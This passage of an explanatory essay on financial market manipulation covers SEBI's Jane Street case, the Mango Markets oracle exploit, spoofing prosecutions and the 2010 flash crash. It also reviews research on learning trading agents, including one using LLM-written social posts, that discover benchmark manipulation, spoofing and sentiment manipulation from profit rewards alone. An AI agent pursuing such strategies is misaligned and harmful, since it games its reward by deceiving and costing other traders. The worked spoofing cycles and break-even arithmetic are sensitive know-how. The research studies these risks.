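In the afternoon, however, Jane Street sold about 1,000 crore more in shares and stock futures than it had bought, and nearly all of the excess was in HDFC Bank futures. Some of its selling therefore looks like a further bet against the bank, whose results had started the fall, and a forecaster might have made the same bet.

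### The other days, and the sum impounded

SEBI's order covers 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025. To find them, SEBI ranked Jane Street's trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30, kept the 19 on which options expired, and examined those minute by minute. It retained 17 and added one from an earlier review. Any trader profits most on days when the price moves in their favor, so this method will find some suspicious-looking days even for an honest forecaster. SEBI says it judged the trading patterns, not the profits. It would help to know how often Jane Street traded in the same pattern on days when it lost money.

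SEBI found the morning-and-afternoon pattern on 15 of the 18 days. On the other three it found what it calls "extended marking the close", which is heavy trading late on expiry day to shift the closing level on which the options settle. This is closer to Athena's method. In one case Moneylife describes, Jane Street sold 2,800 crore of bank shares and futures while holding a 44,154 crore bet against the index, and gained 225 crore from the weak close. The Legal 500 puts the total option profit for the three days at 560 crore.

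In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the National Stock Exchange wrote to Jane Street to warn it against large option positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI found the late-trading pattern on three more days that May, this time with purchases and an options bet that Nifty, a broader Indian index, would rise. The warning is relevant to intent because from then on the firm knew how the regulator saw these trades.

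SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and impounded 4,843.57 crore rupees as unlawful gains, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) put at about $554 million. According to Informist Media, SEBI didn't subtract the losses on shares and futures, the *L* in the break-even formula, from the contract gain because it regarded them as the cost of the scheme.

### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street denies manipulation. It deposited the money on 14 July 2025 while reserving its right to challenge the order, and SEBI lifted the ban, but the firm hadn't resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that bank stocks rose and fell regardless of what the firm did, and rose when it was selling.

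SEBI's own tables partly support this. On the morning of 17 January 2024, ICICI Bank fell while Jane Street was buying. Later that day, IndusInd Bank, Federal Bank and AU Small Finance Bank all rose slightly over the hours when Jane Street was selling them. But a price can rise despite heavy selling if others are buying even more, and it might have risen further without the selling. Neither side's observation shows what the index would have done if Jane Street had stayed out.

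For its other argument, Jane Street told the tribunal that two surveillance reports had already cleared it, as Kochuveedan (2026) reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. The National Stock Exchange wrote one in November 2024, and SEBI's own Integrated Surveillance Department wrote the other in December. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the January day that SEBI later made its main example. The chronology in SEBI's order mentions the exchange's report but not its conclusion. It then records that SEBI set up a new team in December 2024, which saw apparent violations by February.

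If Jane Street's account of those reports is right, two groups of specialists looked at much of the same trading and found no evidence of manipulation. That should lower our confidence in SEBI's case, but how much depends on what they examined. Someone checking only whether share purchases moved share prices could easily miss a scheme that profited from the options. Jane Street wants to see the complaint that led SEBI to set up the new team, its correspondence with the exchange, and full order logs that identify the other side of each trade.

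SEBI replied that it had handed over everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities were irrelevant because it hadn't alleged collusion with them. It also called the amount of data Jane Street wanted "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026. That decision concerns only the documents. SEBI says the matter is still under investigation, and no tribunal has yet ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

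SEBI has meanwhile applied the same theory to two related Indian firms. In September 2026 it accused them of using futures trades to distort prices and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). They allegedly chose smaller, thinly traded shares, where moving the price costs less.

### Mango Markets and borrowing against a pushed-up price

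In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million out of Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform where software handled trading and lending automatically. Mango lent against customers' holdings on the platform, which it valued using a price oracle, a feed of prices from other exchanges. Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a futures contract on MNGO, the platform's own token, then bought MNGO on the exchanges that fed the oracle. The price shot up, the account that had bet on a rise showed a large paper profit, and Mango's software let him borrow against it. *From Means to Medians* (2025), a theoretical paper on benchmark design, puts his outlay at $10 million.

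A loan makes the break-even condition much easier to meet. Suppose a platform lends half the value of a customer's tokens, and the customer holds 1,000 tokens worth $1 each. The customer can borrow $500. If they briefly push the price to $10, they can borrow $5,000. When the price falls back to $1, they can keep the $5,000 and give up the tokens, which are worth $1,000. They never have to sell a token at the high price, and the price only has to stay high until they withdraw the loan.

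Eisenberg's lawyers called this a "successful, legal trading strategy" that the platform had allowed, as Blockworks reports in *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

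The judge set aside the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, as Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) explain in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*. He didn't find that the price-pushing was lawful. He acquitted Eisenberg only of wire fraud, because he found that the evidence didn't show any false statement to Mango. Prosecutors have appealed that acquittal and argue that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

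The court also distinguished what Eisenberg did on Mango from what he did elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a platform's functions can shape what its users may expect of each other, but the court judged the MNGO purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. Mango's software permitted the loan, but that didn't excuse moving the price the software relied on.

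### A learning agent with a stake in the benchmark

People chose the strategy in the Athena and Mango cases, and SEBI says they did in the Jane Street case too. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2021) raises the possibility that an algorithm could learn such a strategy, and argues for changes to the law. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) gives the technical account of the experiment, an early demonstration in a simulated market with one potential manipulator and many background traders. Only the manipulator had outside holdings whose payoff depended on the benchmark.

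The benchmark was a volume-weighted average, which weights each trade price by the number of shares traded at that price. In an earlier version, *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman wrote the manipulator's strategy by hand. In the later version, they also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table in Q-learning. The agent's reward combined its trading gains or losses with the benchmark's effect on its outside holdings, and nobody told it to move the benchmark.

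The manipulator learned to place orders that lost heavily in the market, and its outside holdings more than made up for the losses. Shearer and Rauterberg report that its surplus from trading fell while its surplus from the benchmark rose significantly. (A trader's surplus is the difference between what a share is worth to that trader and the price.) This is much clearer evidence of learned manipulation than a rising profit would be, because an agent that was only forecasting prices would not give up money on its trades to change the benchmark.

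The arithmetic of a volume-weighted average suggests why the orders were so extreme. Suppose 1,000 shares have traded at an average of $10, which is also what they are worth, and the agent buys 100 more at $10.22. It overpays by $22 in all, and the average rises to $10.02. The break-even holding is 22/0.02, or 1,100 units. More generally, if others trade *V* shares and the agent buys *q* shares at *d* dollars too much, then

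$$\Delta B = \frac{q\,d}{V+q}, \qquad L = q\,d, \qquad \frac{L}{\Delta B} = V + q$$

The agent breaks even when its holding equals the total number of shares traded, however much it overpays, because the amount overpaid cancels out. If its holding is larger, overpaying by a dollar is better than overpaying by ten cents, and the formula sets no limit. An agent with a large holding will therefore favour the orders that lose the most money, as long as it can get them filled. In the terms of the earlier cost example, the loss grows only in proportion to the push, so no moderate push is best.

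Unlike the round trip in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulation, this strategy doesn't depend on how price impact grows with order size. It works even if the agent's orders have no effect on later prices, because the inflated trade is included in the average. The agent needs only a big enough holding and a reward that counts it. A firm could create such a reward by accident, for instance by rewarding a trading agent for the value of the firm's whole portfolio when part of that portfolio settles at a price the agent can influence. An obvious remedy is to leave the holdings out of the reward. Designers can also choose a benchmark that costs more to move.

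### Who pays, and what the simulation leaves out

Shearer and Rauterberg found that manipulation raised the total surplus of everyone trading in the market. This total includes the manipulator's gain on contracts tied to the benchmark, but not the matching loss of whoever held the other side, since that party wasn't trading. Surplus from the trading itself fell for the market as a whole. If the manipulator's contracts gain $500, the other side loses $500, so the net effect across all parties is the lost trading surplus.

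The simulated agent had no opponent, which is an important omission. Whoever would lose $500 from a higher benchmark has as much reason to push it down as the manipulator has to push it up, or at least to complain to a regulator.

The background traders were also very simple. They used what economists call zero-intelligence strategies, making offers at partly random prices around their own valuations without learning or planning. If the agent offered far too much for a share, a background trader might sell it one, but wouldn't infer anything from the high price. Real traders would rush to sell at that price, so the agent would have to buy far more than it wanted or withdraw its offer before the average had moved much. The experiment shows that the strategy is easy to learn against traders who don't react this way, but not how well it would work against traders who do.

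The timing of the reward also helped the agent. It received credit for each change in the benchmark as it happened, whereas a real contract usually pays once, at settlement. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, these running rewards add up to the same total as a single final payment. But they make learning much easier, because an overpriced purchase that raises the benchmark is rewarded immediately. With a single payment at the end, the agent would have to work out which of its many orders had mattered.

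Running payments can also mislead an agent that discounts the future. Early in the day, when few shares have traded, one overpriced purchase raises the average a lot, and later trades then dilute its effect. The agent would overrate the purchase because it would count the initial jump in full but the later dilution at less than full value.

Mizuta's genetic algorithm, which was scored only on profit at the end of each run, found a manipulation without such help, but it needed 15 million runs of the market. A much harder test would reward the benchmark agent only at settlement and have it face traders who learn and at least one who holds the opposite contract. But trading firms commonly revalue their positions at current prices throughout the day, and an agent rewarded with those revaluations would get the same prompt feedback as the one in the simulation.

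## Spoofing: orders placed to be cancelled

Athena and the simulated benchmark agent lost money on the trades they used to move prices. A spoofer moves prices with orders he plans to cancel before they trade, so if he succeeds, moving the price costs him almost nothing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in American futures markets and defined it by the trader's intent to cancel.

### One spoofing cycle

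In the invented order book, buyers are bidding for 100 shares at $9.99 and sellers are offering 100 at $10.01. A trader wants to sell 100 of his shares. A market order would sell them immediately at $9.99 each. A limit order at $10.01 would bring in two cents more per share, but only after buyers have taken the 100 shares already offered at that price. To get buyers to act sooner, he can do the following.

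1. He places the order he really wants to trade, an offer of 100 shares at $10.01.
2. He places a false order, a bid for 900 shares at $9.99. The book now shows 1,000 shares wanted at the best bid and only 200 on offer at the ask.
3. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will rise, and some of them buy at $10.01 before it does. The first 100 shares come from the seller who was already there, and the next 100 come from him.
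4. He cancels the bid for 900 shares.

He has made $2 more than he would have by selling immediately. He can then run the cycle in reverse, with a small real bid and a large false offer, and buy the shares back at $9.99. Each cycle earns very little, so he needs to repeat it many times or trade much larger amounts.

The spoofer risks having his false order filled. If another trader sells 1,000 shares into the bids before the spoofer cancels them, the spoofer ends up with 900 shares he didn't want. If the price then falls by five cents, he loses $45, which wipes out the gains from 22 successful cycles.

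The false bid works only on traders who read the order book. If everyone decided what to pay from their own valuation of the company, nobody would react to the extra 900 shares. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a market in which half of the ordinary traders ignore the book and the other half use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid at each price is to succeed. When traders who use the book see a large bid waiting without trading, they conclude that low bids are failing and raise their own, and the spoofer sells to them at the higher prices.

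Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but they would lose useful information, because a large honest bid often means someone expects the price to rise.

### How traders respond to a lopsided book

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured how strongly traders respond, using Nasdaq data from April 2023. They summarised the book by its volume imbalance,

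$$\omega = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

where *V*ᵇ is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and *V*ᵃ the number at the best ask. They called the book buy-heavy when ω (omega) is above 1/3, which means that the bid is more than twice the size of the ask. It is sell-heavy when ω is below −1/3 and neutral in between. In the invented example, the false order moves ω from −1/3 to 2/3.

For Apple shares, they found the following.

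| | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy market orders per second | 0.060 | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Average shares per buy market order | 146 | 111 | 62 |
| Chance that an offer at the best ask trades within one second | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |

Buyers sent a market order about every two seconds when the book leaned towards buyers, and about every 17 seconds when it leaned towards sellers. The orders were smaller in the buy-heavy book, so shares bought per second rose by a smaller factor, from about 9 to 33. On these figures, a seller who could turn a neutral book into a buy-heavy one would raise the chance of selling within a second from 12.9% to 19.1%.

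But this probably overstates what a false order can achieve. A book can be buy-heavy because many shares are waiting at the bid or because few are waiting at the ask. When few are waiting at the ask, a new offer joins a short queue and trades sooner, even if nobody has changed their mind about the price. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* reports that in Apple shares in October 2017, an average of 438 shares waited at the ask when the book was neutral and 189 when it was buy-heavy. A false bid doesn't shorten the queue at the ask, so the spoofer gets only the part of the effect that comes from other traders' expectations.

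The same 2020 paper works out how an investor with five minutes to sell 9,000 Intel shares would spoof if he knew these response rates. He would need false bids for about 10,154 shares to turn an average sell-heavy book into a buy-heavy one. Without spoofing, he sells 80% of his shares with market orders. If he spoofs and there is no fine for getting caught, he uses far fewer market orders and earns about $3,640 more.

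Most of this gain comes from the price, which ends up 52 cents higher on average than it would have without spoofing. The patient selling in the four-step cycle contributes little because the spread is only one cent, and switching from market orders to limit orders saves about $54 before fees. The price rises so much in the model because the other traders respond to the false bids for the full five minutes and never become suspicious.

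### Programs and people that spoofed

In the best-known American cases, people chose to spoof, and they differed mainly in how much of the work they left to software.

In 2011, Michael Coscia had a programmer write two futures-trading programs that placed a small order on one side of the order book and large orders on the other. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as part of one traded, or once the small order had traded in full. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

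Coscia and his firm paid $2.8 million in a civil settlement with the CFTC in 2013. In 2015 a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in the first criminal trial under the Dodd-Frank ban. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in August 2017. The cancellation rules were important evidence of what he wanted the large orders to do.

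Navinder Sarao traded American share-index futures from his parents' house in London. His layering program placed four to six large sell orders at neighbouring prices, a few steps above the best ask, and moved them whenever the market moved. The orders stayed visible to other traders but were unlikely to be filled. He also placed some false orders manually.

Gu and colleagues write that Sarao placed $200 million of orders, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times and made $40 million. The first two figures are for a single day, 6 May 2010, when American share prices crashed, but the $40 million is the CFTC's estimate of his profits over about five years. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and agreed to pay the CFTC more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served in jail and a year of home confinement.

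From 2008 to 2016, traders on JPMorgan's precious-metals and Treasury desks manually placed hundreds of thousands of futures orders that they intended to cancel. In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million, made up of a $436 million penalty, $312 million in restitution and $172 million in surrendered profits. A jury convicted two of its metals traders in 2022; one was sentenced to two years in prison and the other to a year and a day. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) notes that the CFTC's settlement with the bank was a record, and that the case was one of 16 spoofing cases the agency filed and resolved in 2020.

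The largest of these settlements therefore involved no spoofing software. In all three cases a person had the idea to spoof, although software lets one person run the cycle thousands of times a day.

### An agent that could place and cancel orders

In an early demonstration, Byrd tested whether a trading agent could discover spoofing by itself. He used the ABIDES simulator with 1,010 other traders. Five hundred made offers at partly random prices around private valuations, and 500 compared the market price with their own estimate of the share's value. The other ten were fast traders who predicted price movements from the imbalance in the order book, and a false order could mislead only these ten.

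The agent could choose from six actions:

- buy a fixed number of shares at the available price;
- place a bid slightly below the current price;
- sell all its shares;
- cancel its unfilled orders;
- cancel its old bid and place a new one near the current price;
- do nothing.

The agent's input was a short list of yes-or-no conditions, including whether it held shares, whether it had unfilled orders, whether selling would meet its profit target and whether the market had moved since it placed its bid. Its reward was the gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange.

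Before training anything, Byrd wrote two fixed rules with these actions. The honest rule bought when the price looked low and sold at a profit target. The spoofing rule bought the same way, then placed large bids it did not need, moved them as the price moved, and sold once the price had risen enough. Both rules made money, which confirmed that a learner could profit either way.

Byrd then trained Q-learning agents for ten simulated days and tested them on ten more, with ten repetitions. One could only buy, sell or do nothing, while another had all six actions. The table gives average daily results in dollars.

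| Trader | Profit | Detector score | Average result of a book-reading trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Learner with three actions | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Spoofing rule | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Learner with all six actions | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |

The unrestricted learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. Byrd describes the restricted learner as unable to cancel orders, but it also couldn't place a bid below the current price and leave it waiting. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of waiting orders and cancellations, and can't isolate the effect of cancelling.

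The profit of 61,764 also depends on the size of the waiting bids, which Byrd set at 2,500 shares for the main comparison. The learner made 23,644 with bids of 750 shares and 120,997 with bids of 1,500, so 2,500 wasn't the most profitable size.

Byrd trained the detector, a neural network, to recognise an earlier hand-coded spoofer. It gave each run of 20 messages a score between 0 and 1, based only on whether each message was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. It almost never made a mistake on that spoofer's data, and the distinction between orders and cancellations was nearly enough by itself to identify the spoofer. An honest trader who often cancelled bids might therefore also get a high score. A score of 0.755 means that the agent's messages looked much like the spoofer's, but it doesn't show why the agent sent them.

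The losses are better evidence that the learner was misleading other traders. The ten book-readers were the only group that lost money, and they lost over 400 times as much as when the restricted learner was trading. If we multiply Byrd's averages by the number of traders in each group, the book-readers lost about $7 million a day in total. The learner collected less than 1% of that, and the thousand traders who ignored the book collected nearly all the rest. The learner's reward is therefore a very poor measure of the damage it did.

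### How much of the strategy did Byrd supply?

Nobody told the agent to spoof, and no single action amounted to spoofing, so in that respect it had more to learn than the agent of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, whose designers had supplied the tactic. But Byrd designed the lists of conditions and actions so that they could express spoofing, and had already written a spoofing rule with them. One action refreshes a waiting bid in a single step, and one condition indicates when the bid needs refreshing. Byrd also chose the size of the bids, so the agent didn't have to discover that they should be large.

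The agent had to learn to buy first, place false bids while holding the shares, wait, and then sell. Each message cost it a little and brought in nothing until the sale, so it had to connect the false bids with a reward several steps later. The small number of situations made this much easier.

The victims also made it easy. The ten book-readers followed fixed rules and went on losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A real firm would change its program or switch it off long before that. The learner did sometimes lose heavily, and Byrd suspects that this happened when other traders accepted its false bids. (He went on to train guided agents that used the detector's score to avoid spoofing.)

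I think the experiment is good evidence that a simple learner can build a spoofing strategy from ordinary orders when it has few to choose from and the other traders are gullible. It doesn't show whether an agent with a much larger choice of orders would find the strategy, or keep profiting from it as other traders adapted.

### When the best strategy includes a false order

Cartea and colleagues calculated the most profitable strategy in a model of the order book instead of training an agent and watching what it did. They reasoned that a good learning algorithm would eventually reach that strategy.

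Their trader is a market maker, who earns the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the ask. At each step she can place a small or a large limit order on either side, trade one unit with a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders that haven't traded expire before the next step. She knows how many units she holds, *q*, and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. Her reward at each step is

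$$\Delta W - \alpha q^2$$

where Δ*W* is the change in her wealth and α (alpha) is her inventory aversion, which sets how much she dislikes holding a position, long or short. No single action counts as spoofing. Cartea and colleagues define it as a sequence: a large order on one side of the book, followed at the next step by an order on the other side.

A short calculation with their Apple figures shows why this sequence can be the best choice. Suppose the market maker holds one unit, the book is sell-heavy and she has two steps of one second each. In a sell-heavy book, a bid has a 22.0% chance of trading and an offer has a 10.5% chance. In a buy-heavy book, an offer has a 19.1% chance. She earns half the spread on each limit order that trades. For simplicity, suppose also that the book stays sell-heavy unless she places a large bid, which makes it buy-heavy at the next step.

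| Plan | Expected earnings, in half-spreads | Expected inventory penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small bid, then small bid | 0.439 | 4.07α |
| Large bid, then small offer | 0.411 | 3.04α |
| Small offer, then small bid | 0.324 | 2.40α |

If she hardly minds holding inventory, she does best by bidding twice, because bids trade most often in a sell-heavy book. If she minds a lot, she does best by trying to sell straight away. In between, when α is roughly 0.03 to 0.13 half-spreads, the large bid followed by an offer is best. It gives her a good chance of buying in the first second, then tilts the book, giving her a good chance of selling in the next.

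The full model has no final step and lets the book change by itself, but the result has the same form. Spoofing is optimal for some range of inventory aversion if the chances of trading meet two conditions. First, offers must trade most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for bids. Second, offers must trade more often than bids when the book is buy-heavy, and less often when it is sell-heavy.

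Cartea and colleagues report that all six Nasdaq stocks they tested meet these conditions at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second, although Tesla's bids miss the required ordering by a negligible 0.0001 at one second. The conditions are ordinary, since they mostly require traders to buy more eagerly when buy orders outweigh sell orders in the book. The theorem shows that spoofing is optimal for some range of α, but not that any particular firm's inventory aversion falls within that range.

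### Spreads and liquidity

A narrower spread shrinks the range. In the two-step example, both ends of the range are multiples of the half-spread, so halving the spread halves both. As the spread approaches zero, a limit order earns almost nothing and a market order costs almost nothing, so the market maker can use market orders to get rid of her inventory.

Gu and colleagues found something similar in simulation. They varied how closely a market maker's orders clustered around the share's value, and spoofing was much less profitable when many orders were waiting near that value. In these liquid markets, their spoofers behaved more like regular traders. They note that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that liquidity helps a spoofer by letting him trade quickly. Gu's learning agent had much less to discover than Byrd's, because the program automatically placed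 a false bid for 200 units and the agent chose only the price of its real offer.

### Does she want the false order to trade?

In the two-step example, the market maker is better off if someone accepts her large bid, because she earns half the spread on the purchase and the tilted book then helps her to sell. This is true throughout the range in which the strategy is best. She misleads other traders, but she doesn't fit the Dodd-Frank definition very well because she would rather buy than cancel.

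Cartea and colleagues found both motives in their full model. In one comparison, with the market maker holding two units in a sell-heavy book, spoofing in Amazon shares was optimal only when she preferred the false order to trade. In Cisco shares, it was also optimal at some higher levels of inventory aversion, where she preferred the false order not to trade. In their later slides, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) call the whole family of strategies "quote-based manipulation" and use "spoofing" only for cases in which the trader hopes the false order won't trade. García Arenas (2025) uses the word the same way in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, an Oxford thesis with a newer version of the model.

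### What the calculation assumes

Cartea and colleagues describe the market maker's actions as innocuous, and they didn't include spoofing among them. But they did include a large limit order whose only advantage over a small one is its effect on other traders. In the model, at most one unit of the large order can trade, and it has the same chance of trading and earns the same amount as a small order. It differs only in shifting the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. A real trader might place a large order because she wants a lot of shares, but this market maker has no such reason.

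Because only one unit can trade, she also avoids the spoofer's main risk, having most of a large false bid filled. García Arenas later allowed more than one unit to trade and reports that manipulation can still be optimal.

The large order expires before the next step, but the model assumes the book is still tilted when the trader places her real order. Cartea and colleagues justify this by arguing that other traders react with a delay and add their own orders on the same side. For most of the stocks, their conditions still hold if a large order tilts the book only 50 to 80% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it has to do so 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the interval.

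Cartea and colleagues estimated their model's probabilities from Nasdaq data on how traders responded to the order book in April 2023. They then computed the best strategy directly, rather than having an algorithm learn it. Their result is therefore a prediction of what a successful learner would end up doing if its market behaved like the model. They didn't observe a deployed algorithm spoofing, and a learner that stops short of the optimum might never learn to spoof.

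### Two market makers

Cartea and colleagues also put two of these market makers in the same market, one with ten times the inventory aversion of the other. Neither can see the other's inventory. If both place large orders on the same side, the book tilts as before, but if they place them on opposite sides, the effects offset each other.

The two traded Amazon shares at half-second intervals, both starting with no inventory. When each traded alone, they averaged 27 and 15 spoofing sequences over 50 steps. When they used the same strategies in a shared market, they averaged 31 and 33. Each could exploit the tilt the other created, and their large orders almost never clashed.

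They then let both market makers keep learning by Q-learning in the shared market. When both started with no inventory, the market makers averaged 21 and 32 spoofing sequences in 50 steps. When both started with four units to sell, the more cautious one almost stopped spoofing, averaging about one sequence, while the other averaged 15. Cartea and colleagues interpret these results as coordination, reached without exchanging messages, in which one market maker places the false orders and the other benefits from them, which avoids clashes.

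This is the only part of the paper in which algorithms learn by trial and error. Cartea and colleagues started both algorithms with the values they had already computed for a lone market maker, so both began with a strategy that spoofed. The experiment shows how two spoofing algorithms might adjust to each other, but not how an algorithm that had never spoofed would start spoofing.

### From false orders to slanted posts

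Traders read more than the order book, and *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a trading agent that can also influence a social media feed. About every 30 seconds, the agent chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment score between −1 and 1. A small language model turns that score into a post, such as an excited prediction that Apple shares will soar. The agent's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it has no information about what the sentiment score does.

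Another trader reads a sample of recent posts about once a minute, uses a second language model to classify them as positive, negative or neutral, and trades in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both trade in a simulated exchange that replays five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one index fund.

Byrd ran the market 180 times without the agent's posts and 180 times with them. With the posts, the agent's average daily profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to move prices in its favour.

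That conclusion may be right, but the profits alone only weakly support it. They varied by thousands of dollars from run to run. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the $270 increase is about $200, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Both sets of runs used the same five days, so comparing them day by day might give a clearer answer.

The source of the extra money is also unclear. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per day on average, a tiny fraction of the agent's gain. The agent could have profited by using that trader to move the price and then trading against the replayed orders. But replayed orders don't react, so some of that profit might not exist in a real market.

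Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of trading used to train it, and the other trader follows a fixed rule, so it can't learn to distrust the feed. A more convincing test would compare the learned posts with posts of random sentiment, on new days, and check whether the agent's posts turn positive when it holds shares it is about to sell. Byrd suggests replacing the fixed trader with one that learns, which would show how far the agent could slant its posts before the other trader began to ignore them.

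## Flash crashes: moving prices without trying to

A flash crash is a plunge in prices that reverses within minutes. Unlike the spoofers and the agents trained on profit, the seller at the centre of the best-known flash crash did not stand to gain from moving prices. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a selling program to protect its shares against further losses. According to the official account, the program helped drive down the price at which the company was selling.

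### The sell program

The company was selling E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000. Selling E-minis works as insurance for someone who owns shares, because the seller gains when the index falls.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the joint report that CFTC and SEC staff published that autumn. According to the report, the order was for 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the company started a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The media identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

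On most days this rule is sensible, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume counts every trade, so one contract that changes hands ten times adds as much to it as ten contracts sold to people who intend to keep them.

Many of the program's first buyers were high-frequency traders, who rarely hold large positions for long. They soon began selling, often to each other. The joint report found that in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster.

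### The loop in numbers

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, whatever the program does. Each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The program's sales in minute *t* are then

$$S_t = 0.09\,(10{,}000 + m\,S_{t-1})$$

It starts by selling 900 contracts, and then its own sales begin to count.

| Minute | Buyers keep the contracts (*m* = 1) | Six trades each (*m* = 6) | Twelve trades each (*m* = 12) |
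|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,055 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |

If buyers keep the contracts they buy, the program barely speeds up and takes 76 minutes to sell 75,000. If each contract it sells is traded six times, its pace roughly doubles and levels off at about 1,957 contracts a minute. If each is traded twelve times, the pace never levels off, because each extra contract sold adds 12 to the volume and therefore 1.08 to the next minute's sales. The program would then sell all 75,000 in 11 minutes.

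The threshold is 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. For a program that followed 20% of volume, it would be five. The formula doesn't include the price, so the program would keep speeding up however far the price fell.

### Thirteen minutes down, twenty-three back

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price had fallen by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. In the last half-second, sales of only 1,100 contracts lowered it by more than 1%.

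The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, partly because some traders who bought the cheap E-minis sold shares at the same time to profit from the price difference. The falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, which added to the selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices.

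### Was one seller enough?

CME Group, which owns the exchange, thought the report made too much of one customer. It replied that the customer's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the customer accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the bottom (CME Group, 2010). More than half of the customer's selling came while the price was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures fit the joint report, in which the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45.

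The 1.3% is misleading, though, because total volume includes every resale. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with how much longer-term buyers were willing to take. Kirilenko and colleagues used data identifying the accounts on both sides of every trade, and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. While the price was falling, traders building up short positions sold 33,944 more contracts than traders building up long ones bought. The program's sales of 35,000 contracts were about as large as that gap.

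The order was far larger than the usual intermediaries could hold until the longer-term buyers came back. The 16 busiest high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Most of the excess went to traders who move in and out of positions during the day, many of whom were probably selling shares against it. The market might have coped with the order if buyers had been less nervous, and it might have fallen even without the order.

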